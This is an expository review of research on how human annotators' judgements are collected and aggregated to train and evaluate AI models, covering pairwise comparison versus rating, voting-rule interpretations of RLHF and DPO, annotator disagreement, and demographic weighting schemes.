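Every expert in Zhao and colleagues' trial chose painting A at least 52.8% of the time, and one chose it 70.0% of the time. This would be surprising if the paintings' positions were random and the experts had no preference for the first. Better paintings may have appeared as A more often. But if the experts favoured the first painting and all saw each pair in the same order, the same paintings would have gained in every expert's ranking, and the rankings would have agreed more without being more accurate.

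Dsouza and Kovatchev could tell these explanations apart because their students compared answers in pairs and also scored them one at a time. In the comparisons, the students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the rest. When scored alone, the answers that came first in the comparisons received the top score 23% of the time, and the others 16%. The first answers therefore seem to have been slightly better, which can explain the difference in preference without any effect of position.

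### Time

Whether comparing saves time depends on the task it replaces. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes to score one answer against a rubric. Song and colleagues' translators needed about 60% less time per translation when they only chose the better of two than when they marked errors. Marking errors in translations shown side by side took about 20% longer than marking them one translation at a time. Filling in a rubric and marking errors are slow, but they also produce an explanation of the result, which a choice between two items does not.

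Comparing saves less time when the rating task is simple. In the caption trial, a rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5, even though comparing requires more reading. Four of the eight participants were slower at comparing captions for the same image than at rating captions. Minni and colleagues cite a study by Bethi and others (2026) in which comparing paintings took 10 seconds and rating them took 27. Zhao and colleagues' experts also judged paintings, but they took about as long for one comparison as for one rating.

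The lawyers' comparisons might not stay cheap in a larger project. Three answers make three pairs, so each lawyer made as many comparisons as they would have given rubric scores, and had no new text to read by the third comparison. In a large dataset, most comparisons would involve two unfamiliar answers. Even if the time per comparison stayed at 1.9 minutes, comparing would take less time than scoring each answer once only if each answer appeared in fewer than about five comparisons:

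2 × 4.73 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 4.9

The factor of 2 is there because each comparison covers two answers. In the dataset of congressional statements that Licht and colleagues used, each statement appeared in about 22 comparisons.

### Yes-or-no votes and bias against groups

Most of these trials tested comparison against graded scores, marked errors or rubrics, whereas Narimanzadeh and colleagues made their claim about majority votes over yes-or-no labels. A yes-or-no vote records less information than a rating, so comparison might have a larger advantage over voting. But a vote is also quicker than a rubric, so comparison would probably save less time, or none.

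For *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues recruited people in the UK to judge arguments from *Question Time*, a British television debate programme. Three people voted yes or no on whether each of 1,000 arguments was political, and the majority answer became the label. Others compared pairs drawn from 100 of the political arguments and said which was further to the left or right. Agreement was 0.578 for the votes and as high as 0.86 for the comparisons.

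These figures can't show that comparing works better. They measure how well people agreed with language models rather than with one another, and the two tasks were different. Deciding whether a remark is political may be harder than placing a clearly political remark on the left or right. The 100 arguments were also limited to ones that all three voters had called political, which excluded the doubtful cases. The 0.86 measures agreement between whole rankings, in which many individual errors have averaged out.

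Only one trial here tested both methods on the same question, a small design session on language hostile to autistic people. Annotators agreed less when making comparisons than when choosing between two labels. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because annotators can reach high agreement on two-way choices by giving almost everything the same label.

None of these trials measured bias against a social group or tested whether comparing changes how annotators treat text that mentions a group or comes from its members. Their items were mostly translations, paintings, captions, legal answers and chatbot conversations. This is a serious gap in the case for comparison, because Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that crowdsourced toxicity labels are associated with terms for LGBTQ people and race. Their own evidence that comparison reduces bias comes from simulated annotators.

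Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could write several hundred comments in two versions, such as the same insult aimed at "my Muslim neighbour" and at "my neighbour". Some annotators would vote on whether each comment is toxic, and others would compare it with unrelated comments. No one would see both versions of a comment. The researchers would then choose cutoffs so that both methods labelled the same share of all comments toxic, and count how often only one version of a comment received the label. If the version that mentions the neighbour's religion received it more often, the difference would measure the bias.

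## Comparisons from people who want different things

Asking annotators which of two items is better removes the effect of differences in how strict they are, but not of differences in what they want. Suppose a grieving person asks a chatbot for help. Answer A gives practical, secular advice, and answer B offers religious comfort. If 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, recruiting more annotators won't produce agreement, because nobody has made a mistake, but a reward model still has to give each answer a single score.

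### What a single score records

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that A wins:

log (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The gap would be the same if every annotator mildly preferred A and chose it 70% of the time. A chatbot that always gives A would then suit everyone fairly well, but if 30% of people firmly want B, it fails them every time.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review research that treats preference learning as a form of voting. They explain that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split, but that two per annotator can, under some assumptions. Suppose each annotator judges two pairs, each with one secular and one religious answer. If 70% of annotators always choose the secular answer and 30%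 always choose the religious one, everyone chooses the same kind of answer both times. If every annotator instead has a 70% chance of choosing the secular answer each time, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% do. Developers can see this difference only if they know which judgements came from the same person.

Training can turn a gap of 0.85 into a model that almost always gives A. In the formula behind DPO, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by *e*<sup>0.85 ÷ β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start and β is 1, it ends up giving A 70% of the time. But Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800, so a perfectly trained model gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

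Developers can also settle each pair by majority vote before training. If all the annotators vote on the grief answers, A wins, and the recorded label is the same as if nobody had wanted B. With panels of five drawn at random, B wins 16% of the time, so over many similar pairs the gap grows from 0.85 to about 1.6. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects use both comparisons and majority vote.

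### Preference learning as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win, summed over all voters. Mathematicians had known versions of this result for decades, but Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

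If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, ranking answers by their fitted Bradley–Terry scores gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins, which is the Borda count. This is because the fitted scores predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours:

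| | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Blue |
| Second choice | Green | Red |
| Third choice | Blue | Green |

All five voters prefer red to green and two prefer red to blue, so red has 7 wins. Three prefer blue to red and three prefer blue to green, so blue has 6. Green has 2. Red therefore wins the Borda count, although three of the five voters rank blue first.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes shows what happens to the majority:

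| Contest | Actual share of voters | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red preferred to green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue preferred to green | 60% | 78% |
| Red preferred to blue | 40% | 58% |

The model wrongly predicts that most people prefer red to blue, because it can't fit all three results exactly with one score per colour. If a developer settles each pair by majority vote before training, the winner changes to blue, which beats both other colours.

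Green also affects the result, though nobody prefers it to red. With only red and blue on the ballot, blue would win by three votes to two. Green comes directly below red in every ranking, as a slightly worse wording of the same answer would. A chatbot that writes many versions of one answer can therefore raise the score of the best version. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

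The Borda result also assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model of this kind can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

Many datasets also have only one label per comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities in this case. But the majority is then just that one label. In the colour example, whether blue beats red would depend on which of the five people judged that pair.

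DPO resembles the Borda count less than papers often suggest, according to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026). Under DPO, adding a voter who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely, because the new voter also ranks the other answers and may help a rival more. This never happens under a standard version of the Borda count. Holliday and colleagues tested DPO on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 requests, each with four answers ranked by about 17 people. In one case, adding a voter who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%.

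Such cases are uncommon. A single voter could change an answer's probability by at least one percentage point for at most 332 of the 1,399 requests, and at DPO's default setting, between 14% and 20% of those requests showed the problem. The effect was negligible when the starting model was equally likely to give each answer.

### Whether red should win

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the chatbot should answer "blue", because most people prefer it. The case for red is that everybody ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers. They also give the usual objection, that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

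The votes can't settle this, because they don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the voters could rate the colours from 0 to 10:

| | Three voters' ratings | Two voters' ratings | Average for red | Average for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is intolerable to two people | Blue 10, red 9, green 1 | Red 10, green 9, blue 0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Red is a poor substitute for three | Blue 10, red 2, green 1 | Red 10, green 9, blue 8 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

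Both sets of ratings produce the same rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can reliably recover the order of answers by average rating from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Preference learning recovers that order if people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. This condition is plausible when the scatter comes from carelessness, but not when some answers are more divisive than others.

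Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions to show the danger of combining comparisons from people who want different things. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and minus one point to each of the others. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could also be dangerous, since it gives people with extreme preferences more power.

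Annotators who understand the system can also gain by lying. If the three voters who prefer blue claim to rank red last, green's total rises to 5 and red's falls to 4, so blue wins with 6. It's unclear how often annotators do this. An ordinary crowd worker probably has little reason to, but an organised group with political aims might.

### Disputed pairs in real data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody felt strongly. At least one annotator on each side had a strong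 preference in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs to look for causes and often found more than one per pair. The most common was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also frequent causes. Most of these disputes concern taste rather than deeper values, though about a fifth of the MultiPref sample involved different ways of refusing a request.

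Carelessness could explain much of the 39%. If four people all prefer A but each picks B by mistake 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs will have at least one vote on each side. Xu and Jurgens report that people contradict their own earlier answers more than 12% of the time. Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of a real difference than a split vote alone.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models hardly narrowed the score gap between two answers when annotators disagreed about which was better, as they should have. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed which answer was better, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most rated the answers equally. Using smaller gaps to identify the strongly disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead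 of a combined one did not fix this. The models apparently couldn't predict from the text which answers would divide people.

Language models used as judges had a similar problem. One chose a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed about and 73% of those they agreed on. When annotators had disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Developers who test chatbots with such a judge would penalise a cautious chatbot for refusals that many people support.

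Users also disagree about whole chatbots. In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped votes from the website LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of the user's request and calculated how often the majorities in two randomly drawn groups preferred different chatbots. For the five most disputed pairs of chatbots, this happened 42–47% of the time, usually because English speakers differed from others. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini did much better against it among users of other languages than among English speakers.

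These five pairs are the extreme cases, and small language groups will sometimes differ by chance. The users may also have wanted the same things, since a chatbot can write good English and poor Polish. The reason hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot for Polish users, but a developer needs to know it when deciding whether to improve the chatbot's Polish or build one with different values.

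### When both answers express the same values

A comparison can reveal that annotators hold different values only if the answers reflect different values. If both replies to the grieving person are secular, religious and secular annotators will probably both choose the better-written one, and the data will contain no sign that 30% of them wanted something else.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked at how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three answers were written to differ in values, for instance traditional, secular and balanced, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer. The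 researchers also put the requests to 21 language models.

People's choices varied widely within every country. Almost all of the models' answers in English expressed secular values and put self-expression above security. According to the researchers, this matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because it is based on at most about 14 choices per person, split between two kinds of values. Someone with no strong values who chose at random would often appear to lean one way.

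The models' answers lacked variety. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time. When the researchers told models to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't name any particular values.

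To test whether this matters for training, they tried to teach models each of the four kinds of values from preference data. GPT-4o chose the answer in each pair that better fitted the target value, and later judged whether the trained model's answers fitted it better than the original model's. Models trained on answers written separately beat the original only slightly more often than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on answers written together by a single model won about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the test shows that the models could learn GPT-4o's choices, but not whether they would satisfy people with those values.

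The researchers used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the opening request in each conversation, annotators chose among three answers written together and one ordinary answer. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see how a group splits on a request. They can also see whether a person makes similar choices across conversations, because the typical annotator took part in 26.

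The method depends on developers knowing which differences to look for. They can't learn how people feel about length or humour from four answers that differ only in religious values. Deliberately varying the answers may also make people seem more divided than they are over the answers chatbots normally give.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, it predicts an average and a spread. An answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate can then have the same average but different spreads.

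They tested the idea on data from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model was trained without labels showing which criterion they had used. The average scores explained 89% of the variation in the model's predictions when it was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both. The drop with the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels.

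The researchers also used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when they ranked answers by average score, but only 13% when they ranked them by the bottom of their predicted range. The distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

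This rule works well for harmful answers, because an answer that is helpful by one standard and dangerous by another should score badly. It would work poorly for the grieving person, since an answer that 30% of people love and 70% dislike would lose to one that nobody minds. The test also used people answering two different questions rather than people with different values.

The method did less well on disagreements between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the version with an average and a spread on MultiPref, where it predicted annotators' choices 53% of the time, against 66% for an ordinary reward model. Their own version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, matched the ordinary model's accuracy. Given one pair of answers that annotators strongly disagreed about and one that they agreed on, it would identify the disputed pair about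 62% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to act on for a single pair.

A single comparison can't show whether the gap between average scores is small or the spread is wide. If the averages differ by 0.52 and the spread of the difference is 1, A wins 70% of the time, and the same is true if both numbers are ten times as large. The spread has to be estimated from patterns across many pairs, which is easier but costs more if several people judge each pair. Developers still have to decide which answer the chatbot should give.

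### Changing the voting rule

Developers can also replace the Borda count. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that changing the formula for training errors makes a reward model follow other voting rules, each of which satisfies some reasonable requirements and violates others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that developers who keep the standard formula are also using a particular voting rule, even if they mean to stay neutral.

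Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend choosing answers with a *maximal lottery*. This gives each answer a probability, set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average in a majority comparison. Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, approximates this by training a model to write answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. The model being trained learns from the comparisons without first turning them into scores.

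If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the 30% don't get their preferred answer 30% of the time. In the grief example the chatbot would always give A, and in the colour example it would always say "blue". The lottery mixes answers only when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks red, blue, green, another ranks green, red, blue, and a third ranks blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so each colour gets a probability of one third.

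How often cycles occur is uncertain. If people order three answers at random, even a very large group has a cycle only about 9% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2025 result by Liu and others that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this must depend on further assumptions, such as a large number of possible answers.

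Lotteries do have advantages over the Borda count. One is that adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the other answers' chances of being chosen. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof by Gölz and others about how much average satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case because it uses only comparisons. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, the worst case for a maximal lottery is at most about half as bad as for the Borda count, and no method limited to one anonymous comparison per person can do much better.

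However, raising an answer in someone's ranking can make NLHF less likely to choose it. In one CoVal example from Holliday and colleagues, a voter moved an answer up and its probability fell from 59% to 45%. With a weak penalty for straying from the starting model, this effect occurred in about 5% of the requests where a single voter mattered. It disappeared when the penalty was ten times as strong, but a strong penalty also keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, whatever people want.

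The order of training matters too. Holliday and colleagues split the rankings for one request into two batches and applied NLHF to one after the other. The model became almost certain to give a particular answer, but which answer depended on which batch came first. With the weak penalty, at least 18% of requests had some split for which order mattered. DPO doesn't have this problem in theory. Companies often train their models in several stages, so with NLHF, an arbitrary choice of order could determine whose preferences the model follows.

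A maximal lottery can also serve some groups badly. When Khalaf and colleagues used one to choose among chatbots on LMArena, it always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well overall but less well among users of some languages. They propose a *robust lottery*, which chooses probabilities to improve the result for whichever group fares worst. The robust lottery divided its choices among four chatbots and raised the lowest win rate in any language group, though the best-served groups did slightly worse. To use it, developers must know who belongs to which group. The public LMArena data identifies users only by the language they write in, so a robust lottery based on it can protect Russian speakers but not religious people who write in English.

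## What the pool and the aggregation rule do to trained models

When annotators call comments that mention a religious group toxic more often than equally hostile comments that don't, a majority vote can widen the gap. In the earlier example, it grew from 0.10 to 0.18. A classifier trained on enough of these labels learns the wider gap, because a mention of the group helps predict the label. Testing won't reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same kind of vote, since the classifier scores better by reproducing the gap than by correcting it.

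### Training on the share of votes

Developers can avoid this widening by training on the share of annotators who said "toxic". For each comment, the classifier outputs a probability *p*, and training reduces the error

error = −*q* × log *p* − (1 − *q*) × log (1 − *p*)

where *q* is the share of "toxic" votes. The error is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, training pulls the classifier towards 0.6. A majority label replaces the 0.6 with 1 and pulls it towards certainty.

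When similar comments have different labels, a classifier learns to predict a score between those labels. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call each of these comments toxic, and five annotators label each comment. The majority will then label about 68% of the comments toxic, so a classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict about 0.68, while one trained on the share of "toxic" votes learns to predict about 0.60. A share based on five votes is a rough estimate for any single comment, but the errors tend to cancel out over many similar ones.

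*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) mentions that in 2021 Fornaciari and others trained models to predict the distribution of annotators' labels as an extra task, to reduce overfitting.

Keeping every vote means keeping careless ones too. If 10% of annotators choose at random between "toxic" and "not toxic", a comment that nobody finds toxic will still get toxic votes from 5% of annotators on average, and one that everybody finds toxic will get them from only 95%. This hardly matters to a platform that acts when half of people object, but it would mislead one that acts when 5% do. Screening out random clickers first is better than using majority vote, which removes honest dissent along with the mistakes.

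The shares help only if somebody uses them. A platform that deletes every comment scoring above 0.5 treats 0.60 and 0.68 alike, but one that sends scores near 0.5 to human moderators does not. The shares also don't record who cast the votes, so nobody can later give one group's votes more weight.

Disagreement affects test scores too. If 60% of people find each comment in a set toxic, a classifier that always answers "toxic" scores 100% against labels that correctly record the majority view, but only 60% against individual opinions. Munir and colleagues cite work by Gordon and others in which measured performance fell significantly once the tests took disagreement into account.

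### Five ways to handle disagreement

The aggregation rule can also change what a chatbot writes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge answers to prompts related to gender. The answers came from a language model that had no safety filters and was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed to some extent 85% of the time.

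Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages describe odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 35% of men agree. If 40% of White participants find an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants do. Conservatives also rated answers higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. If 40% of liberals find an answer emotionally aware, about 46% of conservatives do.

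The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They took equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, so the amount of data can't explain the differences in results. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

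These results show that a group's judgements affect the trained model, but not that liberal or White annotators are better at teaching models emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for awareness, and the researchers compared its scores with those of two experts on only 50 answers, where they agreed 85% of the time. Other instruction-tuned models have given ratings closer to White annotators' than to Black annotators'. If GPT-4o-mini has the same tendency, it would favour models trained on White participants' ratings. Black participants might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings, but they never saw those models' answers.

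In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on everybody's toxicity ratings and varied the rule for handling disagreement among raters. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models. The number of ratings under each rule follows from the size of the dataset.

| Rule | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
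| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating also left about three times as many ratings as majority vote, and 21 times as many as requiring unanimity. They don't report equalising the amounts, so some of the advantage may come from having more data.

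Averaging is the better comparison because, like majority vote, it leaves one rating per answer. It still reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Averaging also loses the disagreement between annotators, but it keeps information about degree, which majority vote uses badly when three people choose among five options. If they choose 1, 2 and 4, there is no majority and the label is a random pick from the three, while the average is about 2. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than keeping one person's rating. Majority vote's disadvantage might be much smaller with a yes-or-no question or with more annotators.

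A separate test also suggests that the strength of raters' agreement or disagreement matters. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, which also left less data, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches improve safety. Their experiment found that models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, but it didn't measure whether more people felt that the models reflected their views. Keeping every rating also doesn't keep every view in the finished model, because DPO fits one model to all the ratings.

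### A panel chosen by lottery

Developers can also change whose judgements they train on. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this by sortition, the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose their members. They started with the preference dataset PRISM, whose 1,394 usable annotators don't match the US population, and drew from them a panel of 145 people who roughly matched American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

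Developers can also train on everyone in the pool, weighting each person's judgements by their chance of being picked for a panel in the same lottery. Suppose a pool has two people over 50 and eight younger ones, and a panel of four must contain two from each age group. Both older people are always picked, so each has a weight of 1. Each younger person has a chance of 2 ÷ 8, so each has a weight of 0.25. Both age groups then have a total weight of 2 (2 × 1 and 8 × 0.25), which gives each half the influence, as on the panel.

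Reweighting wastes less information than drawing a panel. If answers vary equally within both age groups, the ten weighted people are about as informative as 6.4 unweighted ones, compared with four on the panel. With seven overlapping quotas, people's chances of selection are harder to calculate. Sana and colleagues used an algorithm that makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This keeps people with rare combinations of characteristics from almost always being left out.

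They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO on four versions of the data: the panel, the reweighted pool, the unweighted full pool, and a sample of 230 people that PRISM's makers had marked as representative of the United States. They judged the models against a 75-clause constitution for AI systems that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on for an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the clause, five times per question and in random order.

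For the largest model, the version trained on the panel beat the one trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons and the one trained on PRISM's own US sample in 57.6%. The reweighted version beat the full-pool version in only 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

Sana and colleagues interpret this as evidence for demographic representativeness, but their results make that doubtful. They prove that the reweighted training objective equals the panel's objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. If a better demographic match had caused the panel's success, reweighting, which used more data, should have produced a similar gain. Instead, it gained two percentage points over an even result, while the panel gained almost twelve.

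Even the two points may not come from demographics. The reweighted version also gave each annotator the same total influence before applying the weights, while the full pool gave more influence to people who had made more comparisons.

Part of the panel's advantage could be luck, since the researchers drew only one panel and their confidence intervals don't account for which panel was drawn. Repetition may also have contributed, because the models that saw each comparison more times ranked higher. All versions trained for the same number of steps, but the panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons and the full pool 57,750, so training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times on average, the US sample's 12 times and the full pool's twice.

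The researchers partly checked for this by training the panel and US versions for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other versions. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the panel's comparisons still appeared about 12 times each. Training on 145 people drawn at random, without quotas, would be a more direct test, but Sana and colleagues don't report doing this.

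Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States. A British pensioner could fill a place meant for an older American, although the two may have quite different views. Better representation of Americans would therefore be an odd reason for such a panel to beat an actual US sample. The quotas also left out politics, even though annotators' beliefs often predict their judgements better than demographic traits do.

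The small gain from reweighting is expected, given the studies of annotators. If group membership explains only one or two percent of the variation in judgements, changing the balance of groups can't change most of what a model learns. Reweighting could still matter for the few questions on which groups differ sharply, but the average over 3,000 questions would hide the effect.

### Predicting annotators before combining them

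Both training on shares and reweighting fix how much each annotator counts before training starts, so a developer who later wants a different balance has to retrain the model. The alternative is to train a model to predict what different annotators would say and combine the predictions afterwards.

Gordon and others introduced *jury learning* in 2022. As Fleisig and colleagues describe it, the system learns from individual annotators' ratings and demographic information. Someone then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system predicts how annotators of that kind would rate a comment and gives their overall verdict. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of the system's toxicity decisions, though whether the new decisions are better depends on who should make them.

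Fleisig and colleagues tried to choose the jury automatically. One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets, and the other predicts how particular annotators would rate its offensiveness from 0 to 4. The system then reports the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to the targeted group. If most people would find a comment about Muslims harmless but the system predicts that Muslim annotators would rate it as highly offensive, a platform could send the comment to a human moderator.

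They trained the rating part on about 98,000 comments, each with five ratings, from the dataset that Kumar and others published in 2021. With only the text, the system's predictions of individual ratings were wrong by 0.88 points on average. Adding either annotators' demographic information or their answers to a survey about their online habits and opinions reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. When predicting the average rating of annotators from the targeted group, the full system was wrong by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a system that ignored who the annotators were.

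Much of this improvement may come from the model recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full profile usually identified one person. Fleisig and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by comment, and each annotator had rated about 20 comments, so most people in the test data had probably also appeared in training. Orlikowski and colleagues later found in similar data that demographics hardly improved predictions for annotators the model had not seen. Single traits also helped little in Fleisig and colleagues' tests, where adding only an annotator's race left the error at 0.88.

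The system also has to identify the target correctly. If it mistakes a comment about Sikhs for one about Muslims, it reports the wrong people's view. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled themselves, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

A newer version of the idea predicts the judgements of groups instead of individuals. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses one shared network to read a comment and adds a small module for each group of annotators and each group that comments may target. When an Asian annotator judges a comment about Black people, the judgement trains the shared network, the "Asian annotator" module and the "Black target" module. With four groups of each kind, the system needs eight modules. A separate module for each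 combination would require 16, and some combinations have very little data.

After training, the developer chooses how much weight each group's predicted view gets. Suppose the model gives these probabilities that annotators would call a comment about Asian people toxic:

| Annotators | Predicted probability | Equal weights | Weights by share of users | Targeted group decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
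| Asian | 0.70 | 25% | 10% | 100% |
| Black | 0.55 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Latino | 0.50 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| White | 0.40 | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| **Result** | | **0.54** | **0.47** | **0.70** |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the comment is classed as toxic if all groups have equal weight, harmless if each group is weighted by its share of users, and clearly toxic if only the targeted group's judgements count. The developer can switch between these policies without new labels or further training.

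Gupta and colleagues tested only the policy of letting the targeted group decide. On the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, their model reached an F1 score of 0.65, averaged over groups. A simpler model that received the annotator's group as extra text, as in Fleisig and colleagues' system, reached 0.55, and one that used only the target reached 0.49. The simpler model lacked the survey answers that had considerably helped Fleisig and colleagues' system, so this wasn't a comparison with their full system. When Gupta and colleagues' model had to predict the targets itself, its score fell to 0.59.

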